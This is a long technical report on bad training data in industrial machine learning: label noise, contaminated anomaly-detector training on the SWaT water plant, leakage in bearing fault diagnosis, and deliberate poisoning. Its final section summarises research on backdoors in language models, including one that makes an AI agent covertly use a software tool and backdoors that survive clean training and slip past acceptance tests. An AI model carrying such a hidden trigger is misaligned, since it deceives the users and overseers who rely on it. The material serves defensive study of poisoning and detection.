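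Labeling errors in real data are rarely purely random. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that they depend on the individual example, for instance on whether a picture is blurred or a measurement is off. Difficult cases are therefore more likely to be mislabeled, and scores on a test made up of them may partly reflect labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set chosen to be hard for classifiers, are mislabeled.

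### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

An anomaly detector may need no fault labels, but someone still has to decide whether its training records are normal. If they include an attack or a fault, the detector may learn it as normal, much as the tank alarm's limit rose after an unnoticed overfill. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured this effect in 11 detectors in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026).

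The data came from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. According to *MTS-DVGAN* (2023), the dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, and each record contains 51 sensor and actuator values.

After removing seven signals that never changed, Ozbek and colleagues had 449,919 readings, 12.14% of them from attacks. For ten of the detectors, they divided these at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and fitted each detector only to the normal training readings. They contaminated this pool in three ways:

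- *Random injection* added attack readings, chosen at random, as if they were normal.
- *Similarity-targeted injection* added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- *Feature noise* added small random errors to some of the normal readings.

The injection budgets were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training pool. Because injection enlarges the pool, a 10% budget makes up 9.09% of the final pool. After fitting each model, the team chose the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 score on clean, labelled validation data, then measured performance on clean test data. They ran everything with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs.

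The table gives the clean results and the largest loss across the 12 combinations of method and budget. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. The recurrent version does this for sequences.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
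| Recurrent autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
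| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | Rarity of each value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts that isolate a reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
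| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at 1% was enough to reverse the ranking. The recurrent autoencoder fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, the local outlier factor from 0.876 to about 0.398, nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335 and the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305. The plain autoencoder declined more slowly, to about 0.566 at 10%. The local outlier factor's lowest score was about 0.216, the same as a constant alarm would score on these data.

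The isolation forest got no worse, but it already missed 42% of attack readings on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues judge that principal component analysis and the support vector machine offer the best balance, and both also train quickly. But principal component analysis missed 31% of attack readings on clean data, more than twice the local outlier factor's share.

### Why a few records can matter so much

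The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading. If all the training readings are normal, an attack reading is far from every one of them. Five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make that distance small, however many normal readings there are. SWaT logs about one reading a second, so successive readings within an attack are often nearly identical. A 1% budget adds about 2,800 attack readings, one in 14 of the attack readings available for training. The detector uses a sample of 50,000 readings, which would still contain about 500 from attacks.

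Principal component analysis instead uses the whole pool to find the directions in which the readings vary most. It keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the variance and measures how far a new reading lies from them. Injected readings count only in proportion to their share of the pool. If attack readings lie five standard deviations from the mean in some direction, a 1% share increases the variance in that direction by about a quarter (0.01 × 0.99 × 5² ≈ 0.25), which will often be too little to change which directions the method keeps. The isolation forest builds each tree from 256 readings, of which only two or three would be attacks at a 1% share.

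The autoencoders fall between these groups. They also fit a summary of all the data, but have enough parameters to learn to reconstruct rare patterns as well as common ones.

One unusually long attack in SWaT probably makes the contrast larger. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), it lasted 598 minutes, while all the others lasted less than 30. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) found that this attack accounts for around 65% of all anomalous readings, so random injection takes about two-thirds of its readings from it. A detector that learned to treat this attack as normal, but was otherwise perfect, could score no more than about 0.52, so missing this attack may explain much of the collapse at 1%.

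Similarity-targeted injection did less damage at low budgets, but at 10% it also severely harmed the three detectors that rely on neighbours. A 10% budget covers more than 70% of the available attack readings, so how they are selected hardly matters. Feature noise had little effect at any budget. Its standard deviation was only 15% of each signal's own, which increases the spread of an altered signal by about 1%. A biased sensor or a long run of wrong values could have a much larger effect.

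### How far the SWaT results carry over

The study covers one dataset, SWaT. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on anomaly detection, says researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. Its labels contain errors. The 2021 evaluation found an attack whose start and end times matched nothing in the official list.

Even the clean training pool may have contained some abnormal records. Its source has 449,919 readings and 54,621 attacks, the same numbers that *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives for the attack-period file alone. If the source is that file, most of the detectors learned normal operation from the intervals between attacks, when the plant may not yet have recovered.

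Assuming clean validation data is also optimistic. The team used these data, which included labelled attacks, to reset the threshold each time they contaminated the training data. This corrects for any general shift in a detector's scores. In a plant, the training, validation and test data may all come from one bad export, and there may be no labelled attacks.

The detectors were also not compared under the same conditions. The random division could put one second of an attack in the training data and the next in the test data, which is a form of leakage. The recurrent autoencoder used a chronological division and scored windows of 30 readings, although its injected readings came from the training portion of the random division. The team searched hundreds of configurations for the two autoencoders but left most other detectors near their default settings.

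Abnormal training records did less harm in image inspection. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the normal training images with defective ones. At 16%, the best detector's score for separating good from defective images fell from 89.2 to 84.7 out of 100. The smaller effect may be partly because a scratch on one part seldom looks just like a scratch on the next, whereas one second of a SWaT attack looks much like another.

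### Repeated labelling

The most direct way to check a label is to have a second person label the same item independently. When defects are rare, the percentage of matching labels can overstate how well the two people agree. Suppose two inspectors each reject 50 of 1,000 parts, but only 30 of those parts are the same. They agree on 96% of all parts, but they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

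*Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* used kappa, a measure of agreement, and other measures when three inspection experts relabelled 6,000 automatically labelled images. Such checks are rare in machine-vision research, according to *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026). *Cracks in the Foundation* abandoned independent labelling after its non-experts agreed poorly, and had experts review the labels instead. Experts can also disagree. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a study of medical images, three experts' agreement on which labels were wrong was only 0.42 on a scale similar to kappa.

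Plants can also compare records instead of inspectors' judgments. Poland and colleagues accepted a fault only if at least two of three sources (operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records) supported it. Experts reviewed the ambiguous cases, but the team did not calculate how well the experts agreed. The two-source rule removes many false entries but can also remove a real fault that only one source recorded. The sources may not be independent either, since a technician may copy the controller's fault code into the maintenance record. Similarly, high agreement among inspectors is weak evidence that their labels are correct if they all follow the same wrong instruction.

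### Models that flag suspect labels

Reviewers can use a model to find the labels most likely to be wrong. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this with 15,588 images of used gearbox parts, labelled "OK" or "not OK". They split the images into five groups, predicted the labels in each group with models trained on the other four, and checked by hand every label that differed from the prediction. Over several rounds, the number of disagreements fell from 1,161 to 390. They then reviewed 635 images on which the models were unsure and changed 106 of the labels (17%).

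This method is good at finding isolated labelling mistakes. In the pump example with systematic errors, it would find none of the wrong labels, because a model trained on them predicts the same wrong labels. Using the method on test data can also make a model look better than it is, since reviewers correct the label errors that lower its score but never see those that raise it.

Del Moral and colleagues applied a related idea to repair logs. They reasoned that the same fault should leave similar symptoms, so they kept a replacement only if a model trained on the data before other replacements could predict it. The first version predicted 24 of 94 later replacements and gave 76 false alarms. A refined version, which also learned from earlier false alarms, predicted 30 and gave 67 false alarms. Some of the 64 replacements it missed may have been precautionary. The filter also tends to discard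 rare faults whose symptoms resemble nothing else in the log.

Language models can compare a label with the technician's description. In the wind turbine study, a language model assigned a different maintenance type to 24.5% of the records. The whole labelling job cost about two cents a record. The first author checked a sample of 800 records against their source text. Of 174 changes from one named type to another, the text supported 113, or 64.9%. If the sample is typical, roughly 1,200 of the new labels lack support in the records. A plant could use the model's changes as a list for review, but should not accept them automatically.

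### Robust methods and physical checks

Some methods limit the influence of bad records without finding them. If the tank alarm had used the median and the median deviation instead of the mean and standard deviation, 5% contamination would have set the limit at about 2.33 m rather than 2.77 m. But a robust design does not guarantee a good detector. The minimum covariance determinant is designed to ignore outliers in its training data, yet it had the lowest clean F1 on SWaT and still lost 0.126 with contamination. Robust methods also assume that the bad records are a small and distinct minority, and they can fail to distinguish a legitimate start-up from a fault.

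Roelofs and colleagues instead removed suspect periods before training. Where they saw abnormal behaviour before a customer complaint, they removed all data from the start of that behaviour until four hours after the repair. Where they saw none, they still removed the 48 hours before the complaint. Detectors trained on the remaining data found 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, on average 3.9 days earlier. Efficiency faults that nobody reported would have stayed in the training data as normal operation.

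Physical laws can expose abnormal records without relying on labels. If the level in a tank with a floor area of 2 m² rises by 1 cm a minute, the tank gains 20 litres a minute, so the inflow should exceed the outflow by that amount. If the meters show equal flows, either a reading is wrong or liquid is entering by another route.

*Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on correcting errors in synthetic vehicle repair records. Some repairs had end dates that contradicted the odometer data, which should show no distance covered while a vehicle is in the workshop. The models could query this data, and the best of them filled in every missing value in the logs, but none corrected any of the wrong end dates. Newer models may do better, though a fixed rule that compares repair dates with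 distance travelled could also catch many of these errors.

Checking records against physical laws cannot show whether a state is normal. Mass is conserved in a jammed valve just as in a working one, so the jammed valve's records can pass the check even if they are wrongly labelled "healthy".

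## Test data that overlap with training data

A final test can reveal how bad or missing records have affected a model, but only if the test data are as new to the model as the data it will process in use. Leakage is information shared between training and test data that makes test results better than real performance. It can occur even when no records are copied between the two sets. If both contain data from the same machine, recording or week of production, the model can score well by recognising that shared source.

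Researchers have documented data leakage in detail for fault diagnosis of rolling bearings, which support a turning shaft on balls or rollers between an inner and an outer ring. A ball rolling over a pit in a ring causes a small impact, and an accelerometer on the housing records the vibration. A diagnostic model uses a short piece of this signal to classify the bearing as healthy or as having a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls.

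The signal also depends on things unrelated to the fault, such as small manufacturing differences, how a technician fitted the bearing and how the sensor was mounted. Together, these can identify an individual bearing. If bearing 7 has an inner-ring fault in every recording, a model can give the right answer by recognising the bearing, without having learned what an inner-ring fault looks like.

### Three ways to divide the recordings

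Suppose a laboratory has 15 bearings: five healthy, five with inner-ring faults and five with outer-ring faults. It records each one for 10 seconds at four loads, and a developer cuts the recordings into one-second segments. The developer can divide the resulting 600 segments in three ways:

- *By signal segment.* The developer assigns 80% of the segments to training at random. Almost every test segment then has neighbours from the same 10 seconds in the training data, so the model can recognise the recording itself, including its background noise.
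- *By operating condition.* The developer trains on three loads and tests on the fourth. No recording is on both sides, but all 15 bearings are, so the model can recognise the bearing.
- *By physical bearing.* The developer trains on nine bearings, three of each kind, and tests on the other six. The model has met none of these six, so it has to rely on signs that the same fault produces in different bearings.

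Segments often overlap, which makes a random division worse. If each segment has L samples and starts s samples after the previous one, neighbours share (L − s)/L of their samples. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives an extreme case in which segments of 700 samples start one sample apart, so neighbours share 99.86% of their samples. Raising s from 2 to 100 lowered the precision measured with random division by a median of 0.256, although part of the drop came from having fewer training segments.

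Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) demonstrate the effect with artificial data in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They simulated 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings. Three features weakly indicated the fault, and each of 48 others strongly indicated one particular bearing. The fault features alone allow at most 90.3% accuracy. When the test samples came from bearings in the training data, logistic regression exceeded that limit and appeared better than a small decision tree, which could not memorise as many bearings. On new bearings, the tree was better once the training data included at least four bearings, so a developer who relied on a test on overlapping data would have chosen the worse model.

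### How common the error is

The most widely used bearing dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) explain in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that it has only one pair of healthy bearings, and that the laboratory ran the same artificially damaged bearings at every load. Splitting the data by load therefore puts every bearing in both the training and test sets. In one earlier study they cite, splitting by fault size instead lowered accuracy from 95% to 53%. In another, one model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.5%.

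Vieira and colleagues report that accuracy in four earlier studies generally fell from near 100% to between about 40% and 60%. In one of these studies, *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024), Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues at McMaster University applied six diagnostic methods to two datasets and found drops in accuracy of more than 40%, depending on how they divided the data.

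Study designs that allow this error are the norm. Earlier reviews cited by Vieira and colleagues found them in 40 of 41 papers that used CWRU data. Wheat and colleagues reviewed 55 papers that used bearing data from Paderborn University. They judged that ten were likely to be affected and that only six dealt with the problem properly. The other 39 were in neither group. Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine by condition, and one did not explain its method. All 18 reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small, and the team chose only ten of the papers at random, all from one journal.

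Practice is changing, but unevenly. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that an audit found overlapping segments across the training and test sets of its earlier split. The corrected version holds out a whole operating condition, which separates the recordings but can still leave the same bearing in both sets. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) also splits the CWRU data by condition, but states that this does not test the model on independent bearings.

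### The same model on different test sets

Another possible explanation for the large drops in earlier studies is that holding out some bearings left fewer for training, which made the model worse. Vieira and colleagues controlled for this by training a model once and changing only the test set.

They used a small neural network and three forms of input: the raw signal, its frequency spectrum, and its envelope spectrum, which shows more clearly how often the impacts repeat. Besides the CWRU data, they used data from 17 Paderborn bearings, either healthy or damaged by wear, and 20 bearings from the University of Ottawa. The scores are AUROC averaged over fault types, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect result is 100%.

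| Dataset | What test and training data share | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | No bearings | 87.25% | 90.21% | 87.34% |
| Ottawa | Some bearings, at another fault severity | 90.23% | 94.15% | 93.79% |
| Ottawa | Recordings | 99.88% | 100.00% | 99.88% |
| Paderborn | No bearings | 54.25% | 61.25% | 76.98% |
| Paderborn | Bearings, under another condition | 86.88% | 92.27% | 87.79% |
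| Paderborn | Bearings and condition, in another recording | 98.57% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Paderborn | Recordings | 98.56% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| CWRU | No bearings | 63.17% | 64.34% | 63.89% |
| CWRU | Bearings, at another load | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| CWRU | Recordings | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The team trained on the first part of each recording and tested on the rest, so the training and test segments came from the same recordings but did not overlap. The scores were still nearly perfect.

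Sharing bearings between the training and test sets made less difference in the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. Only the severe-fault recordings in that test set came from bearings that were also in the training data. The laboratory had also recorded every bearing while it was still healthy, so recognising a bearing does not reveal whether it is faulty.

The CWRU gap may overstate the effect of bearing identity. Each fault size in that dataset belongs to a different bearing, so the test on new bearings is also a test on new fault sizes. The Paderborn dataset gives cleaner evidence, and its raw-signal model was barely better than guessing on new bearings. Leakage also hid the advantage of the envelope spectrum over the raw signal, which was almost 23 points on new Paderborn bearings but 1.4 points when the training and test data shared recordings.

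In separate experiments with tuned models, the best average scores on new bearings were 93.12% for Ottawa, 79.56% for Paderborn and 85.06% for CWRU. The CWRU score came from a random forest, a much simpler method that uses hand-made features, and the neural network reached only 74.51% there. The Paderborn score is poor in practice, because to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the model would also flag about 60% of the segments without that fault.

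However, the original Paderborn paper reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently with strictly separate bearings, and a few later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, but their own final tests were not fully independent, because they reused bearings from tuning in other combinations.

### Time order

Randomly dividing plant records into training and test data also lets a model train on records from later than the ones it is tested on. Suppose a pump fails on day 100 and a model has to predict how many days the pump has left. On day 60 the right answer is 40. If days 59 and 61 are in the training data with the answers 41 and 39, the model can interpolate without learning anything about wear. It could not do this in operation, because on day 60 there would be no record for day 61 yet.

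Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, report that careless division of such data can produce a measured accuracy of 99.9% when the true accuracy is about 20% to 60%. They divide the record into continuous chunks before cutting segments, so that no segment spans the training and test sets. But they then assign the chunks at random, which can still put earlier and later parts of one machine's life in both sets. Their bearing data come from a single run to failure, so they cannot test the model on a new bearing.

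*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of security data from industrial control systems, describes randomly splitting time-ordered records into training and test sets as a recurring weakness. The SWaT study described earlier split its data this way for most of its detectors. The review recommends training on earlier data and testing on later data, but warns that segments can still overlap the boundary between the two.

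A gap between the periods reduces that risk. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), a paper on environmental sensors, uses seven-day blocks separated by 36 hours, the shortest delay after which the model's errors were no longer clearly correlated. However, its training blocks come from across the year, so some are later than the test blocks. This design tests how well the model fills in missing weeks, but a plant usually needs to know how well it will perform next month.

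### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Developers often rescale each signal by its mean and standard deviation, fill in missing values or choose the most useful signals before they divide the data into training and test sets. These steps then use the test records as well. Textbooks warn strongly against this, but the size of the effect on the test results depends on whether the step also uses the labels.

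In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested 2,047 tabular datasets and found that fitting the scaling on all rows, including the test rows, raised the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, likewise found almost no effect from fitting the scaling or the median used to fill missing values on all rows. When a dataset has thousands of rows, including the test rows hardly changes a mean.

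Steps that used the labels did more harm. Sharma added random features to eight datasets and selected the best features using all the labels, including those of the test data. The AUROC rose by 1.93 percentage points on average, because some of the random features happened to match the test labels. Replacing a category with the average label of its members added 2.42 points, even though the category was random. In a plant, a developer might replace each pump's serial number with the share of its records labelled faulty. If a pump has five records, a test record's own label counts for a fifth of that value.

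Both studies mostly treat rows as independent, so the small effect of scaling may not hold for a plant whose readings drift. A mean that includes next year's readings gives the model information about a change that has not happened yet. Interpolating the sensor gaps described earlier does the same, because it uses the first good reading after the gap. Sharma's rule avoids both problems by dividing the data first and then fitting every step on the training part only.

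### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set also loses its value when developers keep using it to make choices. Suppose 20 models each catch 80% of faults, and a developer tests them on the same 100 independent faults. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The developer will then report about 87% for a model that catches only 80% of faults in the plant.

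Roth also found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points raised it by 0.045. The gain from picking the best starting point disappeared at about 5,000 rows. Plants with more rows than that may still have the problem, because thousands of readings from six machines may provide little more independent evidence than six samples.

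Developers should make such choices on validation data, and Roth favours using the test data only once. The reusable holdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, instead allows repeated queries and uses methods from privacy research to limit how much each answer reveals about the test data. Without this method, a plant needs fresh test data from time to time, especially if it uses the same set to approve each updated model.

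### Shortcut learning

Recognising a bearing instead of its fault is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but has no necessary connection to it. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues in its handler's posture and expression.

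Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a visual-inspection detector that compares pictures of products with pictures of defect-free ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, but an analysis of which parts of each picture contributed to the detector's output showed that it relied partly on fine-grained noise, including noise in the background. When the team switched to better resizing software, which smooths that noise away, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%.

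This could happen even if no product appeared in both sets. The training and test pictures had gone through the same software, so the original test could not expose the shortcut. Using different bearings for training and testing would not help either if, for instance, every faulty bearing had been recorded with an electrical hum that the healthy ones lacked. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Each class in its main dataset was recorded in a separate session, so even splitting the data by time cannot show whether the model detects attacks or sessions. The paper therefore treats its detection scores as an upper bound.

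### An honest test

The right division depends on what will be new when the model is in use. For a company with 12 pumps at three sites and three years of records, a test could go as follows:

- Before cutting any segments, set aside one whole site, one whole pump at each of the other sites, and the last six months of the remaining pumps.
- Leave a gap before those six months. If a label means "fails within 30 days", the gap should be at least 30 days, because the last training labels already depend on what happens in that time.
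- Fit scaling, feature selection and the model on the training data. Choose settings and alarm limits on separate validation pumps.
- Run the test once. Report the missed faults and false alarms separately for the new site, the new pumps and the later period, with the number of machines and failures behind each figure.

Plants usually store data by sensor and may not know which bearing was installed when the data were recorded. In that case, Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping all the data from some sensors for testing. Holding out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines is safer, because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings.

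Reporting each test's result separately matters because the results can differ widely. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik fixed six tests in advance and measured the F1 score averaged over classes. Their neural networks scored 1.000 on CWRU data at a new load, 0.537 on Paderborn data under a new operating condition and 0.326 on new Paderborn bearings. The average over all six tests, about 0.56, would show neither the perfect score nor the failure on new bearings. The score for new bearings is based on only four bearings, one per class, and repeating the training with different random seeds does not increase that number.

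### When only a few machines have failed

When failures are rare, holding out whole machines leaves few failures to train on. If five pumps have ever failed and the developer holds out two, the model has only three failures to learn from. More recordings of those three are a poor substitute for failures of other pumps. Vieira and colleagues found that, with the amount of training held constant, models trained on more bearings did better.

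A developer can instead train on four failed pumps, test on the fifth, and repeat until each pump has been used for testing once. Every failure is then used for both training and testing, but never in the same round. To get more use from scarce data, Rosa and colleagues train a separate detector for each fault type. Bearings with other faults can then serve as negative examples, so the only healthy pair can stay in the test set.

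Researchers also propose few-shot learning, which aims to learn a new fault from a handful of examples, and transfer learning, which starts from a model trained on other machines. Shamim and colleagues list both as common remedies, but add that in their earlier work, how well transfer learning worked depended strongly on the sensing conditions. Damaging bearings on purpose provides more examples, but the damage may not resemble real wear. In tests by Knap and colleagues, models trained on artificial damage scored at most 0.637 on bearings that had worn out in endurance runs.

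These methods can reduce the number of failures needed for training, but testing still requires real failures. A model that catches both of two held-out failures could still have a false-negative rate of up to 78%, by the calculation used earlier for failure-free records. If it catches five out of five, the rate could still be up to 45%.

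## Deliberate tampering with training data, and plant data kept in models

The bad records described so far got into the data by accident, but people can also contaminate training data deliberately to change what a model learns, which is called poisoning. An intruder may want a detector to miss a particular event, or to raise so many false alarms that operators stop trusting it.

Sending false readings to a finished model is a different attack, known as evasion. If an intruder makes the level sensor report 2.0 m while the tank overfills, the learned alarm, with its limit of 2.30 m, stays silent, but it works again once the sensor reports correctly. If the intruder adds overfill readings to the records before training, the learned limit becomes 2.77 m. The alarm will then sound too late even if the sensor reports the true level, and this may happen months after the intruder has gone.

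Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so the model passes them.

Most research on attacks against industrial detectors has been about evasion, according to Ozbek and colleagues. The evidence on poisoning therefore comes from a few testbeds and from other fields, mainly language models.

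### Where tampered data can enter

A plant's sensors may be spread over a large area while its controllers are in a guarded building, so the sensors are easier to reach. Spare sensors help less against tampering than against faults because, as Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, related sensors usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) note in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that engineers designed many control networks for isolated sites, without encryption or intrusion detection. Many connected devices arrive with default passwords, and companies put off updates that would stop production.

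Someone with access to the historian, an engineering workstation or the script that prepares an export can change the training data without affecting the process, so operators would see nothing unusual. Labels are vulnerable in the same way, since changing one date in a work order can mislabel two weeks of records.

Attackers could also tamper with training data through labelling contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for adapting language models. They add that researchers have studied this route less than tampering with the public web.

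A plant can also acquire tampered data indirectly. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, warns that poisoned data can compromise a model and every model that developers build on it. A plant that buys a defect detector may not know which public images the supplier started from.

Automatic retraining gives an intruder repeated chances to tamper with the training data. If a routine adds each week's readings to that data, the readings can influence the model before anyone has decided to trust them.

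### How much effort poisoning takes

Some large image datasets are lists of links, and the pictures behind the links can change after the curators have checked them. According to the NSA, an attacker could control enough content to poison many such datasets effectively for roughly $1,000, and some, such as COYO-700M, for as little as $60. The NSA also cites an estimate that malicious edits could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in a published copy made before reviewers corrected them.

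These prices do not apply to a plant's own records, because an outsider cannot edit them from the web. An attacker would need access to the site, its network or a supplier. The prices matter to a plant mainly when it buys a language or image model trained on web data.

For such models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

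More complex behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a software tool covertly, in 161 training runs on one four-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Here too, adding clean data did not protect the model, which weakens the case for the NSA's recommendation to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples with clean ones.

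The recommendation may work better for plant detectors. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders, which flag readings they reconstruct poorly. On artificial signals, the tampered data needed grew almost in proportion to the training data, and the larger changes took more tampered data than there was original data. But five similar attack readings are enough to mislead the nearest-neighbour detector described earlier, however much clean data there is. So neither the figure of 250 nor a safe percentage applies to plant models in general.

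A supplier's later training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor but does not always do so. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), later training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, a backdoor planted during a model's initial training survived all the later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Those models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger, so a buyer's acceptance test would probably have missed the backdoor.

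### Testing the drift-or-attack rule

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be poisoning, because intruders often want a large effect quickly.

Abrupt changes in plant data have many innocent causes, such as the recalibrations and changes of unit described earlier. The NSA's examples of drift include an abrupt switch from miles to kilometres.

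The rule also leaves out how rare attacks are. Suppose a plant has 50 abrupt shifts a year from recalibrations, unit changes and new products, and one attack every ten years. Even if every attack causes an abrupt shift, only one in 501 such shifts comes from an attack. An abrupt shift is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though it is a good reason to check the maintenance log.

A gradual change can also result from tampering. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai showed that someone who controls a sensor can shift a regularly retrained detector little by little without setting off its alarm.

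An alarm from an automatic drift detector does not establish whether data have been tampered with. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of data from networks of connected devices, only a small share of a drift detector's alarms coincided with poisoning. Drift and tampering can also happen together. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that tampering during a real change can slow a model's adaptation to it, while tampering in a stable period can cause a false drift alarm and an unnecessary update.

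### What alarm thresholds and time windows can do

Detectors that a plant retrains in operation are not easy to fool. In their 2020 paper, Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed described earlier, from such a detector. They assumed that the intruder knew everything about the detector but controlled only the attacked sensor, and that the plant retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alarm. They could not hide any of the attacks at its original size. The detector had learned how the level in a tank relates to the flow into it, and a false level reading no longer fits that flow.

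When the researchers made the attacks smaller, four went undetected. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth had been too small to trigger the alarm even without poisoning, and lowering the alarm threshold caught it. The result is encouraging, but the paper left out five other attacks on sensors because the detector modelled those sensors' signals poorly, and a plant may have such signals too.

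The 2021 paper was less reassuring. It simulated seven of the attacks, and whether the detector resisted depended heavily on its settings.

One setting that affected the tampering was the alarm threshold, the reconstruction error at which the detector raises an alarm. The default was 0.2, a fifth of a signal's normal range. Lowering it to 0.1 left less room for each false reading, and many of the attempts then failed or needed more tampered data. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

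Lowering the alarm threshold would cause more false alarms in a noisier plant. Suppose a detector checks a reading every 10 seconds and its errors follow a normal distribution. It would raise about 12 false alarms a day with the threshold at three standard deviations above the mean, and nearly 200 with it at two. If the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarms, a lower threshold also excludes more legitimate new data, so the detector adapts more slowly when the process really changes.

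The other setting was the length of the time window that the detector reconstructs at once. Tampering was usually harder with a longer window, because a false reading has to fit more of the readings around it. On SWaT, the average F1 score for detecting all attacks fell only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with windows of 10 to 40 readings. Even with long windows and the lower threshold, some attacks still succeeded.

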